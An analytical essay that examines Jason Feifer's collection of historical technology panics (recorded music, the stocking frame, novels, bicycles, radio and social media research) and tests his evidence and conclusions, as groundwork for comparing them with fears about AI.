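# Jason Feifer's historical case studies of technology panics and their use as AI analogies

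## Jason Feifer's collection of past technology scares

Jason Feifer, an American magazine editor, argues that people have greeted almost every new technology with alarm, and that the alarm has nearly always exceeded the harm. He thinks fear of artificial intelligence (AI) repeats the pattern. His evidence is a large collection of old newspaper stories, essays and medical warnings against things that hardly anyone worries about now, such as the bicycle, the novel and the umbrella. Widespread alarm that later looks out of proportion to the harm a technology did is called a technology panic.

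Feifer is editor in chief of Entrepreneur, a US business magazine. He began as a reporter on a small Massachusetts daily and later worked at Boston Magazine, Men's Health, Fast Company and Maxim. He is also a novelist and hosts a business podcast, Problem Solvers, according to Gillespie's interview for the magazine Reason, *Pessimists Archive Podcaster Jason Feifer Debunks Past Panics*. He says he is not a technologist. His work is about how people and companies cope with change, which led him to the history of technology.

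### From a Twitter feed to a podcast

In 2016 Feifer came across a Twitter account called Pessimists Archive, which posted clippings of people complaining about bicycles, cars and other things that were then new. He recalled in the Charles Koch Foundation's *Pessimists Archive* (2019) that it felt like something he, "in a parallel universe, had made". He had been digging through archives himself, for Fast Company stories about why the same fears come back. He messaged the account without knowing who ran it.

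The owner was Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist who curates the archive as a project on technophobia through history, according to his Daily Beast author page, *Louis Anslow*. He and Feifer decided to make a podcast of the same name. In *How To Balance Creativity With Your Career*, Feifer told Nathan Barry (2021) that neither of them knew how to make one and that each of the first two episodes took about three months. Anslow kept running the feed while Feifer wrote and hosted the show. By March 2019 they had covered 16 topics, from chain stores to the Walkman, Sony's 1979 portable cassette player.

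Fans recommended the show to friends, who refused to listen because the name made it sound gloomy. Feifer hired a consulting firm, Pen Name, which surveyed the audience and offered $50 gift cards to anyone willing to talk on the phone. Feifer reports in *I made changes. It was scary. Here's what I learned!* that the interviews confirmed the problem with the name. He had thought of the podcast as a history show, and was surprised to learn that listeners valued it because it made them feel more resilient about the future.

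On 27 January 2021 the podcast was renamed *Build for Tomorrow*. Anslow's social media feeds kept the old name, as the podcast told its listeners at the time, and by that spring the two men were working separately, by mutual agreement according to Feifer. Feifer told Barry that he now looked for historical stories that listeners could also use in their own lives. The episode list reflects this, with episodes on how to form better memories and how to stop brooding over mistakes alongside histories of boredom and knitting. He also sold a book of the same name to Penguin Random House, published in 2022, and did not think he could have sold a Pessimists Archive book.

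The last regular episode of Feifer's podcast *Build For Tomorrow*, on the myth of "learning styles", came out in February 2023. In March, a notice on the podcast's feed directed listeners to his new show, *Help Wanted*.

Pessimists Archive named its backers on air. The credits of a 2020 episode on election interference acknowledged support "in part by the Charles Koch Institute" and described the institute as looking for scholars and creators who focus on embracing innovation. The episode on recorded music opens with a sponsor's message for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's a16z podcast. Other episodes had ads for an online therapy service and a home wifi company. Feifer told Barry that the podcast earned less than the work deserved, and that outside funding had let him hire a reporter to help.

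### How an episode works

A typical episode had a script of about 9,000 words and used about 50 pieces of audio. Feifer searched newspaper archives, interviewed historians and other experts, and hired actors to read the old clippings aloud. In later years he released one episode a month, and each took roughly a month to make.

The recorded-music episode is a good example of Feifer's method. He begins by playing an early cylinder recording and quoting warnings from the 1900s and 1910s about what such recordings would do to the mind. Mark Katz, a professor of music at the University of North Carolina, and Matthew Thibeault, a music educator, then explain how people heard music before the phonograph and why the machine unsettled them. Feifer next takes three predictions from the best-known attack on the phonograph, a 1906 essay by the composer John Philip Sousa, and asks how each turned out.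 He ends the episode with a lesson for the present.

Feifer checks the predictions, which makes the show more than a string of jokes, but the quality of his checking varies a good deal even within this one episode. For the first prediction, he asks a 104-year-old drummer, who began performing in the 1920s, what she made of records as a young musician. For the second, he calls a wedding planner in Chicago, largely for comedy. He has systematic evidence only for the third, from a paper in which Katz looked at what happened to the numbers of music teachers and amateur players.

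The historian James McWilliams of Texas State University reviewed Feifer's podcast in *Pessimists and Progress*, published in The American Scholar. He called the episodes "deeply researched" and praised the one on bicycles for its fairness. In it, Feifer reminds his audience that cyclists were travelling faster than a galloping horse, and that doctors of the time didn't know what such speeds would do to the body. But McWilliams complained that the show too often falls back on a "whiggish" attitude, which treats history as steady progress towards the present, successful technologies as inevitable, and everyone who objected as an obstacle. He thought the podcast would be better if it questioned the idea of progress itself.

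### Three causes of panic

Feifer set out his general theory in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, published in the Washington Post in November 2018. After years of reading old predictions of doom, he and Anslow had concluded that people have little idea how an innovation will affect the world in the long run, and that the effect is "almost never as bad as predicted" (Feifer, 2018). He allows that today's worries about phones and social media may "turn out to be justified", but says that such warnings have a poor record and can themselves do harm, as when doctors warned women off novels and bicycles. He then gives three reasons why people keep panicking.

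One pattern in these scares is that people expect a new technology to destroy whatever it touches. In the 1920s a dean at Princeton blamed the car for eroding morals, because young people could now drive somewhere other than church on a Sunday. Feifer answers that technology almost never replaces things completely. People use it where it is most useful, and they drive to church as well as to other places. This rebuts the idea that the car would empty the churches, but the essay gives no attendance figures to show whether fewer people went.

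Feifer also argues that people mistake a change in form for a change in substance. When younger people text instead of calling, their elders conclude that communication is dying. Feifer considers communication and community permanent parts of human life that only change form. At the end of the recorded-music episode, he makes the same distinction between "the thing" and "the form". Paper was a form of literature, for example, and the bowling leagues of the 1950s were one form of community. He is confident that the thing always outlasts the form. The distinction is useful against critics who treat one generation's habits as human nature, but Feifer gives no test for telling the two apart beforehand. Almost any loss can be described as a loss of mere form if the thing is defined broadly enough.

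The last cause is protectionism, which Feifer calls "nefarious". When umbrellas appeared in England in the mid-18th century, the drivers of horse-drawn cabs, who did their best business in the rain, spread the idea that carrying one was effeminate. They were protecting their income but presented it as a public concern. Real cases tend to have more than one cause, and the Charles Koch Foundation's profile of the show also attributes the hostility to suspicion of the French, who had taken up umbrellas first, and to a belief that getting wet built British character.

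The essay's practical advice is milder than its tone. Because innovation is "always opposed but rarely stopped", Feifer thinks resisting it is a waste of time. He would rather people discuss sensible limits for children and ways to make new forms of transport and communication safer, which leaves room for rules and precautions.

Feifer later told Boulder Weekly, in *‘Build For Tomorrow’*, that modern human behaviour goes back some 50,000 years, so it is "statistically unlikely" that everything should change during our lifetimes. That reasoning depends on change being spread evenly over those years, but technical change has not been, and most of his own cases come from the last three centuries. In the same interview he said that constant alarm "genuinely slows innovation", a stronger claim than he made in the essay. If opposition often delays a technology but rarely stops it, the harm from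 a panic depends on how long the delay lasts and what people go without in the meantime, which would have to be worked out case by case.

Feifer has also answered the objection that this time is different. Someone on Twitter doubted that newspapers were a fair comparison for social media, which updates much faster. In the 2020 election episode, Feifer replied, with support from the historian Jeffrey Pasley, that speed is relative. To readers in the 1790s, news from Europe that was only six weeks old felt like a revolution in communications. This explains well why each generation feels overwhelmed, but two technologies that feel equally overwhelming may still differ in what they can do.

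### Four phases of change

In his 2022 book, Feifer turns the theory into advice for readers whose jobs or businesses are changing. He divides the experience of change into four phases. The first is panic. In the second, adaptation, people begin to work with what has happened. In the third, the new normal, the unfamiliar becomes routine. In the last, which he calls "wouldn't go back," people have gained something they value so much that they would refuse to return to how things were.

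Feifer explains why panic comes first by pointing to loss aversion, the psychological finding that people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. The imbalance is worse before a change arrives, because people already know what it will take away but can't yet see what it will bring.

People may need deliberate help from a technology's makers to adapt to it. In his interview with Gillespie, Feifer gives the example of the elevator. Early cars had couches and chandeliers because standing up in a moving box seemed so strange. Americans argued for decades over whether an elevator was a room, where a man should take off his hat to a woman, or a form of transport, where he could keep it on. Designers later added a woman's voice to announce "going up" and "going down". Feifer says inventors are so sure of the value of what they have made that they forget other people will not see it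 immediately.

Feifer uses the story of a hat seller, whom a reporter interviewed in 1896, to show people who lose out from a change how not to respond. Cyclists were buying caps instead of fancy felt hats, so the man proposed a law requiring every cyclist to buy two felt hats a year. When Feifer tells this story to entrepreneurs, they laugh, and he then suggests that each of them has done something similar. In Feifer's view, the man should have seen that his business was selling hats and made the ones people wanted.

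The four phases are reasonably sound advice for someone facing a change that will come regardless, but as a general account of change they cover only the changes that turned out well. A technology that people tried, regretted and gave up would never reach the last phase.

### Choosing the cases

The collection is the result of two rounds of selection. Anslow's feed gathered complaints and dire forecasts from old newspapers, not the full range of opinion about new devices. Feifer then picked subjects for the podcast from that material and his own research. In the early years, his explicit rule was to choose things that are now "totally settled", to the point that hardly anyone knows people once objected to them. The umbrella fit this rule better than television, because people still say about television what they said at the start. The Washington Post essay accurately describes the result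 as "dozens of innovations now taken for granted".

The rule mattered to Feifer because he meant to draw an inference about people today. He told the Charles Koch Foundation that enough time has passed to say definitively that people in the past were mistaken, and "if they were wrong then, today's people are likely wrong, too".

Feifer made one early exception for vaccination, which he regarded as settled among scientists but not in the wider culture. Colleagues had to talk him into the episode, and he kept it to a smallpox outbreak in Boston in 1901. The rule later loosened, and the show took up live disputes over smartphone addiction, election interference and sex robots. The election episode includes some hopes that failed. In 1928 American magazines expected radio to strengthen democracy and help voters understand government better, but by the mid-1930s, Feifer notes, Europeans were worrying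 about how effectively Hitler was using it. He also conceded to the Charles Koch Foundation that some old fears are still being tested, including the fear of what television might do to politics.

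## Recorded music and knitting machines: fears of replaced work

Feifer has told the story of recorded music twice, first in January 2017 and later in a reworked episode called "How to see gain where others see loss". In the first, he suspected that the musicians who raised the alarm were mostly protecting their own position. In the second, he treats the alarm as a reasoning mistake that anyone might make, which he calls extrapolating loss. A person sees that a change will take one thing away, infers that it will also take a second and then a third, and ends up feeling that everything is at risk.

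His main example is John Philip Sousa, the American bandleader who wrote "The Stars and Stripes Forever". Sousa gave more than 15,000 concerts in 40 years. He would list about four pieces on the programme and play about twelve, choosing encores to suit the audience, which no machine of the time could do. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, Sousa (1906) attacked both the phonograph and the player piano, which plays itself from a roll of perforated paper. Some of the essay is plainly comic. He imagines a regiment marching to war behind a huge phonograph mounted on a 100-horsepower car, and says he is happy to be called an alarmist.

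### Sousa's predictions

Feifer examines four of Sousa's predictions across the two episodes, including that local musical style would disappear. Sousa wrote that families used to send for a music teacher because a neighbor's child had started lessons, but now they bought a rival player piano instead. Feifer takes him to mean, at least in part, that young players would copy records and never find their own style. He asked Viola Smith, the 104-year-old drummer, about this, and she said she picked up extra ideas from records but they could not change her whole way of playing.

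Smith's example is weak evidence because she was a successful professional who toured theatres and nightclubs, while Sousa was worried about households where nobody would take up an instrument. One player's memories also can't show whether styles grew more alike across the country. Katz, the music professor, thought there was some truth in the fear that they would, because people began to treat recordings as models of how to perform. Feifer replied in 2017 that imitation is how a style improves, and gave the rock band Nirvana as an example. He was defending the change, not showing that it didn't happen, and he left the exchange out of the reworked episode.

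Sousa also worried about dances. A country dance band had to rest, which gave people time to talk, but a machine could play all night. The wedding planner told Feifer that guests would take a break when they wanted one, even if the DJ never slowed down. Her reply is enough to answer Sousa's narrow claim about breaks, since people can stop dancing while music is playing. Feifer didn't ask her about the violinist, guitarist and melodeon player who lost an evening's work to the machine.

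Sousa's more serious prediction was that amateurs and their teachers would vanish. He wrote that working-class Americans owned more pianos, violins, guitars, mandolins and banjos than the rest of the world, and that these instruments gave work to a great many teachers. But people were now buying machines instead of the cheaper instruments. He argued that children who could hear music without effort would stop practising, and that eventually only machines and professionals would be left.

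Feifer answers that Katz's research found the opposite, with the numbers of music teachers and amateur musicians both rising in the early years of recording. In that study, *The Amateur in the Age of Mechanical Music* (2012), Katz draws mostly on American examples and says his claims hold best for the United States. He also takes a broad view of amateur music, with case studies of karaoke, hip-hop and music video games. Sousa made a narrower prediction, that ordinary people would stop learning to sing and play.

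Census figures only partly support Feifer's claim. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* combines musicians and music teachers in one count. The last column below divides that count by the national population.

| Year | Musicians and music teachers | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 139,112 | 151 |
| 1920 | 130,165 | 123 |
| 1930 | 165,044 | 134 |

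The number fell by about 6% in the 1910s, when phonographs were spreading quickly through American homes, and then rose by 27% in the 1920s. Sousa's "host" of teachers clearly did not vanish, but over the 20 years the number grew by 19% while the population grew by about a third. The figures are limited evidence for either side of the argument, because a rise in teachers could hide a fall in performers, or the reverse, and the census did not count amateurs.

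Instrument sales offer another partial check. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the value of American piano and organ production rose by 35.9% between 1904 and 1909, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse of music in the home. But the piano trade also made the player pianos Sousa was complaining about, and he had said that the cheaper instruments were no longer selling. Together, the evidence is strong enough to reject his prediction of extinction, but not to support a claim that records led far more people to take up instruments.

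Sousa looks less foolish over a longer period. Open Culture's *Composer John Philip Sousa Warns of the Threat Posed by Recorded Music* asks how many households today make music together, and quotes the New Yorker critic Alex Ross, who advises readers to think about how much has changed before dismissing Sousa. Most people now hear mostly recorded music. Amateur musicians survived, but playing and singing at home became less important once they were no longer the only way to have music there.

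Feifer most enjoys Sousa's last prediction. If mothers let the phonograph sing their babies to sleep, Sousa asked, would children not imitate it and become "simply human phonographs"? Feifer tests this against his own household. He plays a clip of his son objecting to a song about walking, admits that the boy would rather hear children's pop on Spotify, and reports that his children love his lullabies at night. He has no evidence on whether parents in general sing to their children less than they did in 1906. Sousa hardly meant the prediction literally, though. That June he had made a similar joke to a congressional committee, saying that vocal cords would disappear as the human tail had, and the official record notes laughter.

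### Sousa's royalties

Feifer ends the story with Sousa changing his mind. Sousa had refused to go near a microphone, but in September 1929 he performed on the radio and received admiring telegrams from almost every state. He later made recordings too. Katz explains that Sousa had realised how much money recordings could bring him. In the reworked episode, Feifer concludes that Sousa discovered "gain follows loss".

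The chronology is wrong, because Sousa's bands were recording stars long before he wrote the essay. Columbia's first catalogue, in 1890, had 50 cylinders by the US Marine Band, which he then led, according to Lost Magazine's *John Philip Sousa vs. "Canned Music"*. By 1897 more than 400 of the band's titles were on sale, according to Smithsonian Magazine. His later civilian band continued to record, including two new marches in 1919 and 1920, about a decade before his radio debut (Library of Congress, 2020).

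Sousa mostly stayed away from the recording sessions. The music historian Warfield (2009) reports in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* that he conducted at only three sessions, all after 1906, though the civilian band made some 1,770 recordings. The record companies used the band's recordings against him at the congressional hearings. A lawyer for one company said that Sousa was helping to silence the nation's young voices "for the almighty dollar". Sousa replied that the band's management had made the arrangements and that he took no part.

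Sousa's real grievance was over copyright. Under American law in 1906, a company could put a composer's march on a cylinder or piano roll, sell as many copies as it liked and pay the composer nothing. Congress was considering a bill to change this, and Sousa wrote in the essay that the bill was his immediate reason for publishing. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that piano rolls were not copies under the existing law. The Copyright Act of March 1909 then gave composers control over the first mechanical reproduction of a work. After that first reproduction, anyone could make their own version by paying two cents per copy.

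Katz told Feifer that Sousa was really worried only about his publishing income, not about amateurs. Warfield agrees that the main motive was financial but shows that the two worries were connected. Amateurs who learned Sousa's marches from sheet music at home then paid to hear his band, and people who heard the band bought the sheet music. "The Stars and Stripes Forever" was sold in versions for piano, zither, mandolin, guitar and banjo. If these customers stopped playing and only listened to records, Sousa would lose sales of both music and tickets, and until 1909 he had no royalty on records to make up for it. By 1923, with the royalty secure, he no longer mentioned the threat to amateurs and was praising Thomas Edison, the phonograph's inventor, for doing more than anyone to promote good taste in music.

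In 2017 Feifer conceded that Sousa had a point about copyright, but the reworked episode omits it, which weakens the episode's main lesson. Feifer now recommends that anyone facing a big change ask three questions: what are we doing differently because of this new thing, what new skill or habit are we learning, and how could we put that to good use? If Sousa had asked them, Feifer says, he would have seen that a musician could now reach people anywhere without travelling, and that he was defending a system that limited his earnings.

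But Sousa already knew that records reached people. Columbia's vice-president told Congress that Sousa, in his Marine Band days, had sent the company advance scores of new marches so that it could record them before the sheet music came out. He lacked a right to be paid, which the three questions don't cover. He got it through a public campaign, and the alarm about amateurs helped to win sympathy. Feifer says that nobody in this story won by looking backwards. No one did stop the phonograph, but Sousa did well by fighting over the terms on which companies could use it.

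### Sound film and the musicians' union

Ordinary musicians had more to lose than Sousa did. Cinemas hired them to accompany silent films until the late 1920s, when recorded sound synchronised with the picture replaced them. Feifer says an estimated third of working musicians lost their jobs to machines in cinemas and elsewhere, but he does not say whose estimate it is. The 1930 census can't confirm the figure because it counted people by their usual occupation, whether or not they had work. The Depression, which began soon after sound film arrived, also makes it hard to say how many of the jobs would have gone anyway.

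The American Federation of Musicians fought back with publicity. Its president declared in 1928 that musical machines were a serious menace to cultural growth, and the union later ran a long series of newspaper advertisements. In one of them, a robot with a guitar serenades a woman who looks pained, and the union explains in the text that a robot has no soul and so cannot love. Readers could join a Music Defense League. The music educator Matthew Thibeault told Feifer that the union introduced the phrase "live music" so that people would think of recordings as dead. The advertisements support Feifer's view that the campaign presented a job dispute as a moral one, but musicians' jobs really were at risk.

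The union's new leader, James Petrillo, turned to strikes. Union musicians refused to make records from 1942 to 1944 and again in 1948. Petrillo wanted any radio station that played a record to hire as many live musicians as had played on it. When someone asked what the musicians would do all day, he said they would listen to their own music. During the first strike, President Roosevelt appealed to him to give way and looked into whether the government could force an end to it.

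Feifer says the strikes won musicians a few more dollars and had consequences Petrillo never expected. Singers were outside the union's ban, so record companies made them the lead performers, sometimes with no instruments behind them. Small labels opened, and radio stations imported records from abroad. By the end of the second strike, singers had replaced bandleaders as the stars, and pop music was beginning to replace the big bands. The strikes probably hastened this change, but big bands were also expensive to run and had to cope with conscription, wartime fuel rationing and, from 1944, a heavy federal tax on nightclubs with dancing.

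"A few more dollars" also understates the settlements. Record companies agreed to pay a royalty on their sales into a fund, which the union used to hire musicians for free public concerts. Some of the income from records therefore went to musicians whom records had put out of work, though the cinema jobs did not come back.

In the reworked episode, Feifer acknowledges that loss is real and that change is easier for some people than for others. He points to the new jobs that recording created for studio musicians, engineers, promoters and DJs. He does not show that the people who lost work got these jobs, and there is generally little reason to expect that they did. For example, a violinist who had spent 20 years in a cinema pit probably did not have the skills to be a sound engineer. Jim Ramsburg, a former disc jockey who started in radio in 1954, told Feifer that he missed the big bands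 and had helped to kill them.

Feifer acknowledged in 2017 that the long-term effect of recording on musicians' livelihoods is unclear. He cited a record-industry lobbyist's claim that the number of Americans calling themselves musicians had fallen by 41% since 1999. Others discredited the figure by examining how the government counted musicians. Thibeault, who was living in Japan at the time, told Feifer that he would pay $30 or $40 there to hear a small local band, while in the United States the same five players might split $100. Since Japan had more technology, he argued, the cause of musicians' low pay had to be how much people were willing to pay for music.

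### Knitters and the stocking frame

Feifer draws a similar lesson from knitting. He says knitters displaced by machines went on to create styles such as Fair Isle and Irish cable sweaters, so the change enriched the craft.

The dates don't fit, because nobody who lost work to the first knitting machine could have knitted a Fair Isle or Aran sweater. William Lee, a Nottinghamshire clergyman, built that machine, the stocking frame, in 1589. The coloured patterns of Fair Isle, a small island between Orkney and Shetland, are hard to trace back before the middle of the 19th century. They became fashionable in the 1920s, after the Prince of Wales wore a Fair Isle jumper to play golf. The cabled Aran sweater of western Ireland dates from around the beginning of the 20th century, despite stories about ancient family patterns.

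A looser version of the claim is easier to defend. As machines took over plain stockings, hand knitters in Shetland turned to goods that machines made badly, first fine lace shawls and later patterned jumpers. The new work took more skill, but the women who did it did not prosper. Merchants commonly paid them in goods instead of money, and a government commission investigated the practice in 1872.

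The Luddites, the most famous opponents of knitting machines, complicate the story further, because those in Nottinghamshire operated the machines themselves. They were framework knitters, a trade the frame had created, and they made stockings on Lee's type of frame, usually at home or in small workshops. When they began smashing frames in 1811, they targeted employers who cut pay rates, hired workers without a proper apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon came apart at the seams. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the accepted rates.

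The knitters also tried legal means. In 1812 they petitioned Parliament for a bill to regulate their trade, which the House of Commons passed but the House of Lords rejected. That same year, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. Over the next few years, courts there and in the northern textile districts hanged some Luddites and transported others to Australia.

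Britain's stocking trade grew while its workers got poorer, so the growth of an industry is a poor measure of how a technology affects the people in it. The country had roughly 30,000 stocking frames in 1812 and about 48,000 by 1844. Most knitters rented their frames from employers or middlemen and owed the rent even in weeks when they had little work. New workers kept coming in and wages fell, until "as poor as a stockinger" became a proverb. A royal commission documented their distress in 1845, but Parliament did not abolish frame rents until 1874, when steam-powered factories were already replacing the hand frames. Sousa, who was rich and famous, won his royalty within three years of publishing his essay.

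## Novels, bicycles, radio and comic books: fears for minds and bodies

Sousa and the framework knitters were defending their own incomes, but the people who raised the alarm about novels, bicycles, radio and comic books were mostly doctors, teachers, clergymen and journalists who feared for others, usually women and children. Feifer treats all four alarms as false, but the end of an alarm shows that the critics were wrong only if evidence refuted their claim. Sometimes nobody ever tests the claim properly, and often people get used to the new thing and stop worrying.

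### Novels

In his Washington Post essay, Feifer quotes a doctor's verdict from 1852: "insane, incurably insane from reading novels". His link leads to Middlebrook's New England Almanac, a popular yearbook, not a medical journal. Some doctors did believe that novels could cause insanity. Victorian writers cited the French psychiatrist Étienne Esquirol in support, and a West Virginia asylum listed novel reading among its reasons for admitting patients between 1864 and 1889.

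Feifer's claim that people thought novels made women infertile comes from Catherine Golden, a professor of English at Skidmore College. In *The Novel*, a 2018 episode of Feifer's podcast, Golden says she has seen the argument perhaps 20 to 50 times. Victorian medical writers held that a woman had a limited store of energy, which she needed for reproduction and used up by reading. They linked heavy, unsupervised reading of popular fiction to painful menstruation, infertility, nervousness, insanity and death. Feifer doesn't quote a Victorian doctor making the claim.

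He later made the claim more loosely, telling Gillespie that "everyone believed" novels could make women insane and infertile. Golden estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 novels came out in the Victorian period, and women bought, borrowed and wrote many of them, so plenty of people can't have believed it.

Two of the episode's quotations also don't support its story well. Feifer introduces "Novel Reading, a Cause of Female Depravity" (1797) as an article in a British medical journal. It appeared in the Monthly Mirror, a London magazine about manners and the theatre, and the passage he reads out is about a daughter's dishonour, not disease. He also quotes Florence Nightingale, the nursing reformer, on people left exhausted "like those who live on opium or on novels". Feifer lists her among people who wanted women to have less to do in the world, but the line comes from *Cassandra*, her protest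 against the idle lives that families forced on women.

Feifer is more careful with Plato. Collections of old warnings about technology often include Socrates's claim in the *Phaedrus* that writing will make learners forgetful, and the psychology paper *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* cites it as a complaint that a technology would degrade the young. Feifer asked a specialist, Susan Sauvé Meyer of the University of Pennsylvania, who told him that Plato was warning readers not to confuse reading something with understanding it. Feifer then dropped the passage as an explanation for hostility to novels.

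Critics also worried about children. In 1818 Thomas Jefferson described the passion for novels as a "poison" that turned young minds against wholesome reading. In 1883 the New York Times reported, under the headline "Ruined by Dime Novels", that two boys who had shot a streetcar driver were addicted to cheap adventure stories. As late as 1931 the educator Angelo Patri advised parents of bookish children to keep fewer books in the house and arrange other activities, such as a trip to the cinema.

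Feifer concludes that the worst claims were "flat out false" and that "time has settled the debate". He is right about infertility and mass insanity, since generations of women have read novels without either result. The moral claim is harder to dismiss. Golden says critics feared that novels would make women dissatisfied with their lives and eager for things they couldn't have. Novels may well have had some of that effect, and Feifer suggests that they broadened readers' understanding of the world. He and the Victorians disagree mainly about whether that was harmful. The historian Leslie Butler told him that scholars still debate how much novels contributed to the anti-slavery movement and early ideas of human rights, and Feifer sensibly doesn't claim that novels led directly to either.

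### Bicycles

In his 2017 episode *The Bicycle*, Feifer claims that people thought the spinning wheels of bicycles caused insanity. His source is a New York Times item from August 1894, headed "Lunacy in England". Its writer blames cycling for a rise in insanity and explains that a rider who watches the front wheel turn begins to reason in a circle. Feifer says this is what "the doctors thought".

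The 1894 item is almost certainly a joke. It cites "the ablest and most experienced of British lunatics" as its authority for the spinning-wheel theory, and claims that hundreds of English cyclists have each killed between 10 and 20 people and that mild clergymen ride off leaving the dead on the pavement. No serious medical source for the theory has come to light. The killers in the item are men, but in Feifer's retelling to Gillespie, people believed the wheels "could make women insane". McWilliams, the historian who reviewed the podcast for The American Scholar, repeated the theory as something opponents of the bicycle really believed.

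Doctors did warn women about cycling. In his essay, Feifer cites a doctor who wrote in the Medical Press and Circular in 1896 that cycling risked "retroversion of the uterus", a backward-tilting womb. Doctors now regard this as a normal variation that rarely causes trouble. Arthur Shadwell, a British physician, popularised the term "bicycle face" for a strained expression he blamed on the constant effort of balancing. Another British physician, Arabella Kenealy, warned in 1899 that vigorous riding could give women masculine features and endanger their ability to have children.

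Feifer says that doctors "routinely" gave such warnings about women's reproductive organs. In *Bicycle face*, Bartholomew, MacKrill and Bartholomew (2026) found that a few doctors spread the scares through newspapers and magazines, while most of the profession was cautious or sceptical. The New York journal Medical Record would not accept Shadwell's claims without statistics. The American doctor Sarah Hackett Stevenson said a cyclist's expression was no different from a straining swimmer's.

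Other doctors reassured women. *Is Cycling Bad for Women?*, an 1896 summary in Review of Reviews, reported that Henry Garrigues, a professor of gynaecology, dismissed the fear that stronger muscles would make childbirth harder. The same year, Dr W. H. Fenton wrote that a healthy woman could cycle "with as much impunity as a man", in an article that a Utah newspaper reported as *Cycling for Women*. The satire *Cyclomania Morbus* mocked the "cyclo-mad doctors" who found a new disease in every rider's headache. Because doctors in the 1890s disagreed about cycling, the bicycle is weak evidence that experts as a group misjudge new technology.

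Feifer writes that the goal of the warnings, "of course", was to give women "less intellectual and physical access to the world". Bartholomew and colleagues broadly agree, and some opponents said so themselves. The anti-feminist writer Eliza Lynn Linton thought the chief danger of cycling was the "intoxication which comes with unfettered liberty". But Linton and Kenealy were both women, and a doctor could sincerely believe in a medical risk while sharing the prejudices of the time. Feifer was less sure when he spoke to Gillespie. He said he always wonders whether people really believed in the health problems or found women's freedom threatening.

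The critics were partly right about that freedom. They predicted that the bicycle would let women travel without a chaperone and dress more practically, and it did. The Atlanta pastor who blamed women's cycling on a "personal devil" saw much of the same change as the American suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony, who said the bicycle had done more to emancipate women than anything else in the world.

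Some physical dangers were real too. Riders of the penny-farthing, with its huge front wheel, often went head first over the handlebars. In 1881 a committee was considering whether to let bicycles back into New York's Central Park. Samuel Hoff told the committee that a cyclist had hit one of his horses and overturned his buggy, breaking his arm. The park later lifted its ban, and police arrested people who rode too fast. The safer bicycle of the 1890s, with two equal wheels and air-filled tyres, removed much of the danger to riders. Better design and traffic rules solved these problems, which the complaints had helped to identify.

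Feifer argues that fears about the bicycle were almost the exact opposite of the truth. His main example is an 1897 California newspaper article that recommended cycling as a treatment for insanity, which doctors had supposedly said it caused in 1894. If the 1894 item was a joke, there was no such reversal. He also points out that the craze was already fading in the late 1890s, as richer riders moved to trams and cars and manufacturers began selling bicycles for children. The alarm faded partly because the bicycle no longer seemed new or fashionable.

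### Radio

Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, complained in 1935 that "no locks will keep this intruder out". In *Chills and thrills*, Dennis surveyed magazines and journals of the 1930s and 1940s and found that the possible harm from radio "thrillers" was among the most publicised issues in broadcasting. The experts who commented relied heavily on psychoanalytic ideas about emotion.

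Feifer's example is a 1941 paper in *The Journal of Pediatrics* by the American pediatrician Mary Preston. According to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Many took them in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, had worse general health, and ate and slept less well.

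Feifer describes the paper as a warning about radio's effects on children and leaves out the films. Preston was worried about violent stories, a narrower concern that later critics raised about television and video games. Her comparison also can't show that the dramas caused the symptoms, because anxious children may have listened more, or troubles at home may have led to both the listening and the poor sleep.

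He says that radio "did not turn out to turn children into helpless addicts" and asks why nobody remembered the lesson. But he cites no later study that followed heavy listeners or tested Preston's findings. When children moved on to television, people worried about that instead. Josette Frank (1949), also of the Child Study Association, wrote that parents would probably come to accept radio and comics and learn to use them "as we have learned to use books". *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* offers evidence that people who grew up with a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Such familiarity can calm people whether or not the technology is harmful.

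### Orben's cycle and the social media evidence

Amy Orben, a psychologist then at Oxford, found Preston's paper while writing her doctoral thesis on social media and teenagers. She told Feifer in a 2020 episode that Preston seemed to be having "exactly the same conversation" about radio that she and her colleagues were having about social media. She later developed what she calls the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics, named after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder up a hill forever.

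The cycle begins when a new technology changes how children or another supposedly vulnerable group behave, and people connect it with some wider worry, such as crime or mental illness. Orben thinks this is more likely when people believe in technological determinism, the idea that technology is the main force changing society and that society can do little to steer it. Politicians then take up the worry, because blaming a product is easier than blaming voters or their own policies, and they turn to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory of how technologies affect people and make little use of earlier research on radio or television. They work too slowly to guide policy, and before they reach an answer, public attention, political attention and funding have shifted to a newer technology.

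Feifer retells most of this accurately but makes the ending more dramatic. In the extract from his book in Future, Andreessen Horowitz's online magazine, the last step is a "low-information free-for-all" in which the media and politicians seize on early findings and chaos follows. Orben mainly complains that researchers make so little progress. She wants better evidence so that governments can act sooner to make technologies benefit society.

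Feifer and Orben also differ over determinism. Feifer rejects the idea that technology simply acts on people, and says at the end of the episode that social media "don't limit us and don't shape us", because people put into them whatever they need. This goes to the other extreme. Orben told him that people and technology influence each other, and that children's backgrounds, parents and motives matter too. Feifer's earlier conclusion that innovation is rarely stopped is also close to the fatalism Orben criticises, since it encourages people to adapt to a technology more than to change it.

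Orben's best-known study, published in 2019 with the psychologist Andrew Przybylski, used three large surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Researchers can analyse such data in a huge number of defensible ways, depending on which questions they combine and which background factors they allow for, and may choose one that gives a striking result. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran many thousands of these analyses and examined the full range of results. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Well-being was linked nearly as strongly to eating potatoes and more strongly to wearing glasses.

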